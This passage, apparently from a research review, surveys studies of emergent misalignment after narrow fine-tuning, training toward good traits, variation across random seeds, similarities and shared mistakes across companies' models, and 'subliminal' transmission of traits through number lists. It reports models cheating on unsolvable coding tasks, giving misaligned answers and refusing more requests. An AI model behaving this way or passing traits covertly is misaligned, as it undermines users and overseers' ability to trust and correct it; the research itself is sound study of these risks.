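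The two studies conflict less over model size than they seem to, because Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only above 200 billion. The studies also agree on insecure code in smaller models. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers in the newer study was 0% after training on insecure code, but 17% after training on sycophantic answers. Whether a small model shows the effect can therefore depend on the dataset.

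### How well the finding has lasted

The claim that fine-tuning on narrowly bad data causes broad misalignment has lasted better than a claim about GPT-4o could have, because researchers can repeat the procedure on models that did not exist in 2025. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models. Seven clearly changed in the expected direction; Gemma-4-31B changed little except in deception. The size of the effect differed between models.

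The two most recently released models were also the least susceptible, with scores of 0.079 and 0.001. If future models resist too, the claim will apply only to an earlier generation. But Qwen3.8-27B may have scored lowest only because training had less influence on it. The researchers trained a small add-on instead of the full model, and in Qwen3.8-27B the add-on changed the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers.

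The kind of misalignment varies too. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had given misaligned answers to the original eight questions at exactly the same rate. In 68% of these pairs, the scores for at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions on average but still increased discrimination. A general law of misalignment could therefore predict the overall rate correctly without predicting which misaligned behaviors a model will show.

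The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and looked for the last one without a statistically significant increase in misalignment. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by that checkpoint. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came after 8 of 40 steps. Stopping early could therefore prevent most of the misalignment, although a checkpoint without a significant increase may still be somewhat more misaligned than the original model.

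*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closer to a formula. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell:

misalignment ≈ *a* − *b* × log(training loss)

Each halving of the loss then adds about the same amount of misalignment. Changing the learning schedule made little difference. To forecast misalignment from this relation, a developer would have to know *a* and *b* for the model and estimate, before training, what the loss will be.

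Changing the training data can easily change two things at once, as happened in an experiment on reversing misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The apparently lasting realignment had depended on answer length as well as on the quality of the advice, so the first experiment did not meet Woodward's standard for an intervention.

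### Rewarding good behavior

If the effects of narrowly bad training can spread, the effects of good training might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with invented conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and education. Rewards in these conversations favored 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model was trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computing power.

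The researchers also tried a version with only health conversations, and one that kept the conversations from all twelve domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits.

| Conversations | What the reward favored | Result relative to the usual training |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Good traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests, significantly so on 30 |
| Health only | Good traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health |
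| All twelve domains | General helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 tests |

Rewarding good traits significantly improved scores on seven of the 10 tests in the last row. The conversations were the same, so the improvements came from the reward. The health-only model even cheated less on coding tasks that it could not solve honestly, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score on a misalignment test from Betley and colleagues rose from 0.84 to 0.88, which could be due to chance.

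Some of the overall improvement came with more refusals. The model trained on all twelve domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases that both models answered, the twelve-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to test whether earlier training on good traits would protect against emergent misalignment. The score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.36 in a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the model trained on good traits. The experiment had no comparison model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might offer the same protection. Tice and colleagues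 pretrained models on documents about well-behaved AI, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment.

Like emergent misalignment, the OpenAI result is a claim about a training procedure, but it has been tested much less. Its error bars cover variation among test answers, not among repeated training runs. Other researchers could try the method on open models, but they can't repeat the original experiment without OpenAI's usual training data.

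### Why a direction is not a formula

A developer who wants a behavior to occur at a particular rate needs to know how much a change in the data will shift that rate, as well as in which direction. In a 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image model that should draw women in each profession at a target rate. Matching the training images to that rate fails partly because of bias amplification, in which a model is more biased than its data. In image classifiers, this happens mainly when a person's group is easier to recognize than the category the classifier has to learn.

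A simple hypothetical formula shows what the developer lacks:

odds of a woman in the output = (odds of a woman in the training images)^*k*

If *k* is 1, the model's outputs match its training data. If *k* is 2 and women appear in 30% of the training images for a profession, they appear in only about 16% of the outputs. The developer would need about 40% in the training images to get 30% in the outputs. With that 40%, the output share would be 35% if *k* were 1.5 and 23% if *k* were 3. Adding women to the training images raises their share of the outputs for each of these values of *k*, but the developer has to know *k* to work out how many to add.

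Estimating *k* would require models trained on several shares. The Pythia experiment compared two amounts of changed text at only one model size. Its largest model ended up with the opposite bias on WinoBias, which shows that changing the wrong amount of text can reverse a bias instead of removing it.

The formula also has to count the right feature of the data, which may not be obvious. Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether models learn a fact, such as the capital of France, from documents that mention both "France" and "Paris". They replaced those documents in the stretch of training just before the model learned the fact. Accuracy on such facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, 17% to 44% of the documents in that stretch. A formula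 that counts joint mentions would therefore predict that accuracy falls, but not by how much.

The effects of separate changes to the data may not be additive either. Removing discussion of AI lowered the 45% misalignment rate of Tice and colleagues' base models by 14 percentage points, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. Making both changes gave about the same result as adding good examples alone, whereas the sum of the two reductions would have put the rate below zero. A formula for several changes to the data would need a rule for combining them, as well as terms for when each change occurs and what post-training follows.

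Fitting even a simple curve for one kind of text could take about 300,000 hours of computing. That assumes 15 runs, with three random seeds for each of five amounts of the text, at the computing time per run that Tice and colleagues report. Adding the text at the end of pretraining would take far less computing, since one version of their experiment needed only a billion extra tokens per model. But a curve fitted to late additions might not hold for text that a developer mixes in from the start.

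## Do separate training runs produce the same traits?

Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so they could not tell how much their results would vary between runs of the same recipe. To establish a law about a training regime, researchers have to separate the effect of the recipe from this chance variation. The most direct way to measure the variation is to repeat a run and change only the random seed.

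### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 copies of BERT for two million steps. One of their tests measured gender bias by having the models identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation, across occupations, between a model's preference for "he" or "she" and the gender balance in US labor statistics.

Accuracy hardly depended on the seed, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this spread came from the small classifier that the researchers trained on top of each copy, so they trained 25 more classifiers on each of a few copies. Two of the copies still differed clearly, with average correlations of 0.37 and 0.57, which showed that the pretraining seed had also changed how biased the models were.

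The researchers then trained every copy for another 50,000 steps on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, with decreases for most seeds. But the treated models ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated range. Someone who compared one untreated model at 0.1 with one treated model at 0.4 would have concluded that the swap made bias worse. Comparing each model with its own earlier state avoids this mistake.

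The pretraining seed mattered more on unusual questions. The researchers fine-tuned the copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test items, copies with different pretraining seeds gave the same answer 90% of the time. They agreed only 82% of the time on items designed to defeat the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share words ("The judge near the pilot slept" does not imply "The pilot slept"). Accuracy on these items varied by nearly 20 points between seeds. Tests that resemble the training data can therefore make separate runs look more alike than they are. This matters for dispositions because developers worry most about what a model will do in situations its training did not cover.

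### Ten seeds at five sizes

BERT fills in hidden words and is small by current standards. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with models that predict the next token. It added nine runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to 50 runs and producing about 7,000 new checkpoints.

Most of what they measured was stable across runs. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy, and their internal representations came to encode grammar and word meaning at about the same training steps. This fits the consistent learning order that Michaelov and colleagues found across architectures.

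Agreement on individual questions was much lower. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of questions, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62%. Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy and still answer more than a third of the questions differently. Agreement was highest early on, at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had learned very little. The researchers suspect that all of them had settled on the same wrong default answer, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that models have learned the same thing.

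Scores for gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests. They may be right about their own tests, but the two copies of BERT show that changing the seed can make a real difference to bias.

In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, loss jumped during training and accuracy dropped. Statistics of the weights distinguished these runs from the others long before their accuracy fell, but reliably forecasting final performance required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computing time. Ten runs are also too few to estimate well how often such failures happen, and no run in the study was larger than 410 million parameters or went through post-training.

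### When runs fall into clusters

So far, different random seeds have mostly produced results scattered around an average, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where runs separated into distinct groups.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every question in the training data fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a shortcut that depends only on word order, so a model could learn either. The researchers then tested the models on new sentences, where the correct rule gives a score of 100% and the shortcut gives 0%. They varied the share of other training sentences whose structure favored the correct rule, and trained models with 80 random seeds on each mixture. When the share was 10%, some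 runs scored close to 0% and others scored between 80% and 100%.

Model size changed the pattern. With the share at 90%, most three-layer models scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore describe a typical small model, or a mixture of larger models, none of which scores near 70%.

Zhao and colleagues found that training runs split into low-scoring and higher-scoring groups near a threshold in the mix of training data. They reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs scored near zero and the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing.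 Above 20%, all 80 runs were in or near the higher-scoring group. Runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not split this way at 10%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the skills a small model could learn compete for its limited capacity, and that the starting weights and the order of the data affect which ones it learns. Far below the threshold, almost no run acquires the ability, and far above it, almost every run does. In between, small early differences can decide the outcome. The probability of success may rise gradually as the model grows or the data improve, but anyone who trains only one model per size sees a sudden jump. Unlike the ability, pretraining loss did not split into separate groups across seeds. Averaging over seeds therefore works well for loss but may not work for other measures.

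These experiments concern rules and formats, but there are hints of the same thing in dispositions. Three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned with one seed and not with the other. Two seeds per model are far too few to show that outcomes cluster, but a developer working near a threshold would see results like these.

A hypothetical example shows how clusters change what a law has to predict. Suppose a developer runs one recipe ten times and measures how often each model abandons a correct answer when a user objects:

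| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | 4% | 91% | 6% | 7% | 88% | 5% | 95% | 8% | 6% | 90% |

The average is 40%, and no model is within 30 points of it. Six models give in about 6% of the time and four about 91% of the time. If *q* is the probability that a run ends in the high group, then

average = *q* × 91% + (1 − *q*) × 6%

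With *q* = 0.4, the average rate is 40%. If a change to the data raises *q* to 0.6, the average rises to 57%, although models in each group behave exactly as before. A useful law for this recipe would therefore predict both *q* and the rate within each group. When *q* is 0.4, a developer who will train only one large model needs to know that there is a 40% chance of a very bad result, which the average rate alone does not show.

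Estimating *q* takes many runs. A result of four out of ten is compatible with any true value from about 12% to 74%. Studies so far have commonly used three seeds. If *q* is 0.4, there is a 28% chance that all three runs fall in the same group, which would hide the clusters. Reliably detecting a rise in *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 would take nearly 100 runs of each recipe, which is feasible for the small transformers that Zhao and colleagues used but not for a commercial model.

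### Similar words from different companies

Models from different companies give very similar answers on some tests, even though they differ in much more than the seeds that distinguished Sellam and colleagues' copies of BERT. Parikh asked 44 models from more than a dozen developers for any word, four times each. "Serendipity" made up 41% of all answers, and 27 of the models chose it at least once. Agreement was even higher on narrower requests. Oak made up 94% of answers when the models were asked for a tree, hammer 94% for a tool, and rose 91% for a flower.

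Parikh then made the request in 44 languages. The models settled on a favorite in each, but it was "serendipity" only in English. The favorite was the word for sun in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, the word for peace in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic, and the word for cat in Japanese and Polish. If the models were translating a single favorite concept, these words would all mean the same thing. The preference seems to come from something specific to each language, such as the text available in it.

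Other traits differed by company. In Parikh's tests of social pressure, models of the same generation tended to be alike in whether they held their position, but the way they held it varied with the company that made them. Meta's models questioned the user's plan more than others did, while OpenAI's rarely warned of consequences, named the user's feelings or mentioned their own nature. Six of the 17 style features that Parikh tracked differed by company, and release date did not explain those differences.

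The same set of models can therefore look uniform or varied, depending on the trait. The generational trend suggests that many developers made the same change at around the same time, though the tests can't identify what it was.

### How much similarity is surprising?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined longer answers. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They reported 25 models in detail. A separate program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the researchers could score how similar any two answers were. Scores near 1 mean the answers are very similar.

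The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of the same line of phone cases shared several phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison proves little, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary whoever writes them. They looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. The similarity scores for such pairs were typically 0.70 to 0.72, so the least similar models in the original study were no more alike than answers expressing different ideas. Jiang and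 colleagues describe the random pairs only as a reference for the scale.

Some of the effect remained, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit.

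Only a comparison with people can settle whether models give similar answers because they imitate human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on creative tasks and reported that the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. If that result holds up, imitation of ordinary human writing can't fully explain the similarity, because a model that imitates many writers should vary as much as they do.

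### Shared mistakes

Shared wrong answers seem to be better evidence of a common origin than shared right ones, just as a teacher suspects copying when two students make the same odd mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing results on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to check how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

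| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and found that the models' deviations from human ratings were correlated too.

Models from the same company agreed on mistakes more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

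The baseline is again too low, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. If 75% of the models that err choose one wrong option, 15% choose another and 10% choose the last, two models that err independently will agree about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). That is the figure from HELM, and it requires no link between the models except a tendency to choose the same wrong option. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would be marked wrong for choosing the same correct option. This could be one reason why better models seem to share more mistakes.

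Tempting wrong options can't explain all of the agreement between models, however. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. Agreement this close is hard to explain unless the models have a common ancestor or one is a version of the other.

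### Four possible causes in training

If models resemble each other more than the task alone would explain, their developers may have trained them on much of the same human writing, on answers from one another's models, by the same methods, or toward the same tests. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open. Researchers could test these explanations by changing one factor at a time, because each implies a different result.

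| Possible cause | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Overlapping human writing | Base models trained only on text from before chatbots already have the trait, and lose it when they train on a different collection |
| Text written by other models | The trait changes when another model writes the training answers to the same prompts |
| Copied methods | Models trained on unrelated, human-written data acquire the trait under one method and not under another |
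| Shared tests | The trait changes when developers choose among the same checkpoints using a different test |

Pythia's training text predates ChatGPT, so researchers can use Pythia models to test whether a preference comes from human writing. If the models give "serendipity" an unusually high probability after a request for a word, the preference did not start with chatbots. The test has to use probabilities because a base model may not follow the request. Models trained on newer web text are unsuitable because that text mixes human writing with a great deal of chatbot output.

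There is already good evidence, in at least one case, that training on text from other models can affect a model's traits. Blank and colleagues changed which models wrote the preference data for Olmo 3, and sycophancy rose or fell accordingly. This result doesn't show that commercial models came to resemble each other that way, because their developers rarely disclose whose answers they trained on.

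The effect of a copied method is harder to isolate because developers usually copy a method along with its data. Two companies that both use preference optimization don't necessarily end up with the same trait, as the results for OLMo and Tülu show.

Shared tests can make separately trained models alike in two ways. The models may have seen the questions in training, in which case they should agree less on new questions of the same difficulty. Or developers may keep whichever checkpoint scores best, which selects for whatever the test rewards. Kalai and colleagues explain confident guessing in this second way, and new questions would not reduce the guessing as long as the scoring stayed the same.

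### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Searching training data for a trait may not reveal whether model-written text passed it on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of transmission, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed much the same procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and asked it for its favorite animal. The student often answered "cat".

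Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required a teacher and student with the same base model. Their theoretical explanation relies on a shared starting point, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change *d*, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

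Δ = η*Jᵀ Jd*

where η is the step size. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is *d* · Δ = η|*Jd*|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student partly toward the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, and other traits can come along. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the same calculation gives no such guarantee.

Later experiments disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it usually disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite about add-ons, and also reports that transfer did not require the same starting weights, training text, model size or architecture. That study used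 base models, while Nief and colleagues used finished assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

Number lists pass traits between model families only weakly, if at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen in both directions. The student's preference never rose by more than about a point, and it often fell. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million lists from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Llama student went from never naming cats in 1,000 answers to naming them in a few percent, while a Qwen student trained on the same lists named them in 57% to 80%. Each of those settings had only one seed. The same study cites work in which ordinary written text carried traits across families more readily than numbers did.

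These results mean that removing every visible example of a trait from model-written data does not rule out that the data transmitted it. To test for this, a researcher has to swap the teacher model or train without its text. But a hidden signal in unrelated text is unlikely to explain why many companies' models resemble each other, because the signal is much weaker when the student and teacher have different base models. Text that openly displays the trait is a more plausible explanation. If a trait passed strongly to students that share the teacher's base model and hardly at all to others, that would suggest a hidden signal.

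### Replaying evolution

Biologists have long argued about what it means when separate lineages evolve the same trait. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the early animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in Canada, and letting it run again. He thought small accidents would lead evolution to a different result each time, and that nothing like humans would be likely to appear. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that such accidents matter much less, because only a limited number of designs work. The main evidence for this view is convergence. For example, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and retina.

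Separate training runs of small models produced some of the same traits but not others, so there is no reason to expect one answer for every trait. Accuracy and the order of learning were much the same in each run. This fits Conway Morris's view that evolution would produce similar results if the history of life could be rerun. The strength of gender bias and the choice between two grammatical rules depended on chance differences between runs, which fits Gould's view that evolution would turn out differently.

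Comparing models from different companies is a separate test, because these models also differ in design and data. If several independently developed models share a trait, the trait does not depend on the features that differ between them. It may still depend on features they have in common. Nearly all current models, for example, learn by predicting text, much of it from the same Internet. A shared trait would therefore support a law that holds across current ways of building models, but it would not show which common feature causes the trait or whether the trait would persist if that feature changed.

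The philosopher John Beatty extended the idea of contingency in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995). He argued that a generalization about living things either follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes what evolution happened to produce. Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two gene copies has an even chance of reaching a child is the second kind. It holds because of how cells divide, which evolved and could evolve further, so Beatty did not count the rule as a law of nature.

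Generalizations about language models divide in a similar way. The lower bound on how often base models state false birthdays follows from mathematics. The finding that newer models resist a trailing "right?" depends on what companies have recently chosen to build, which could change next year. A training-level law partly avoids this problem by naming the training recipe it applies to. It can remain true after developers abandon that recipe, although it would then apply to no models in use. By Woodward's standard, such a law can still explain outcomes within its limits.

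### Counting relatives

The argument from convergence works only if the cases are independent. Humans and chimpanzees both have five fingers because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so the two species count as one case. Similarly, if a developer makes ten assistants from one base model and all ten share a trait, the trait may have arisen only once, in pretraining.

A standard formula shows how quickly relatedness reduces the evidence. If a trait has the same correlation *r* between every pair of *n* models, their average is only as informative as that of

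*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. For 44 models and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to fewer than five. With a correlation of 0.5 it comes to two. Real models are not all equally related, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a long list of models from a few companies clearly contains much less information than its length suggests. The same applies to the 349 models from Hugging Face, where people often upload many fine-tuned versions of one base model.

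A better test would use a few base models trained from random weights on documented data, and would count each lineage once. Even separate base models may be related if one developer used another's model to write or filter pretraining text. Qwen's developers used their own earlier assistants in this way. Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. The Google and Writer models had different names and developers, and only their nearly identical mistakes suggested that they should count as one.
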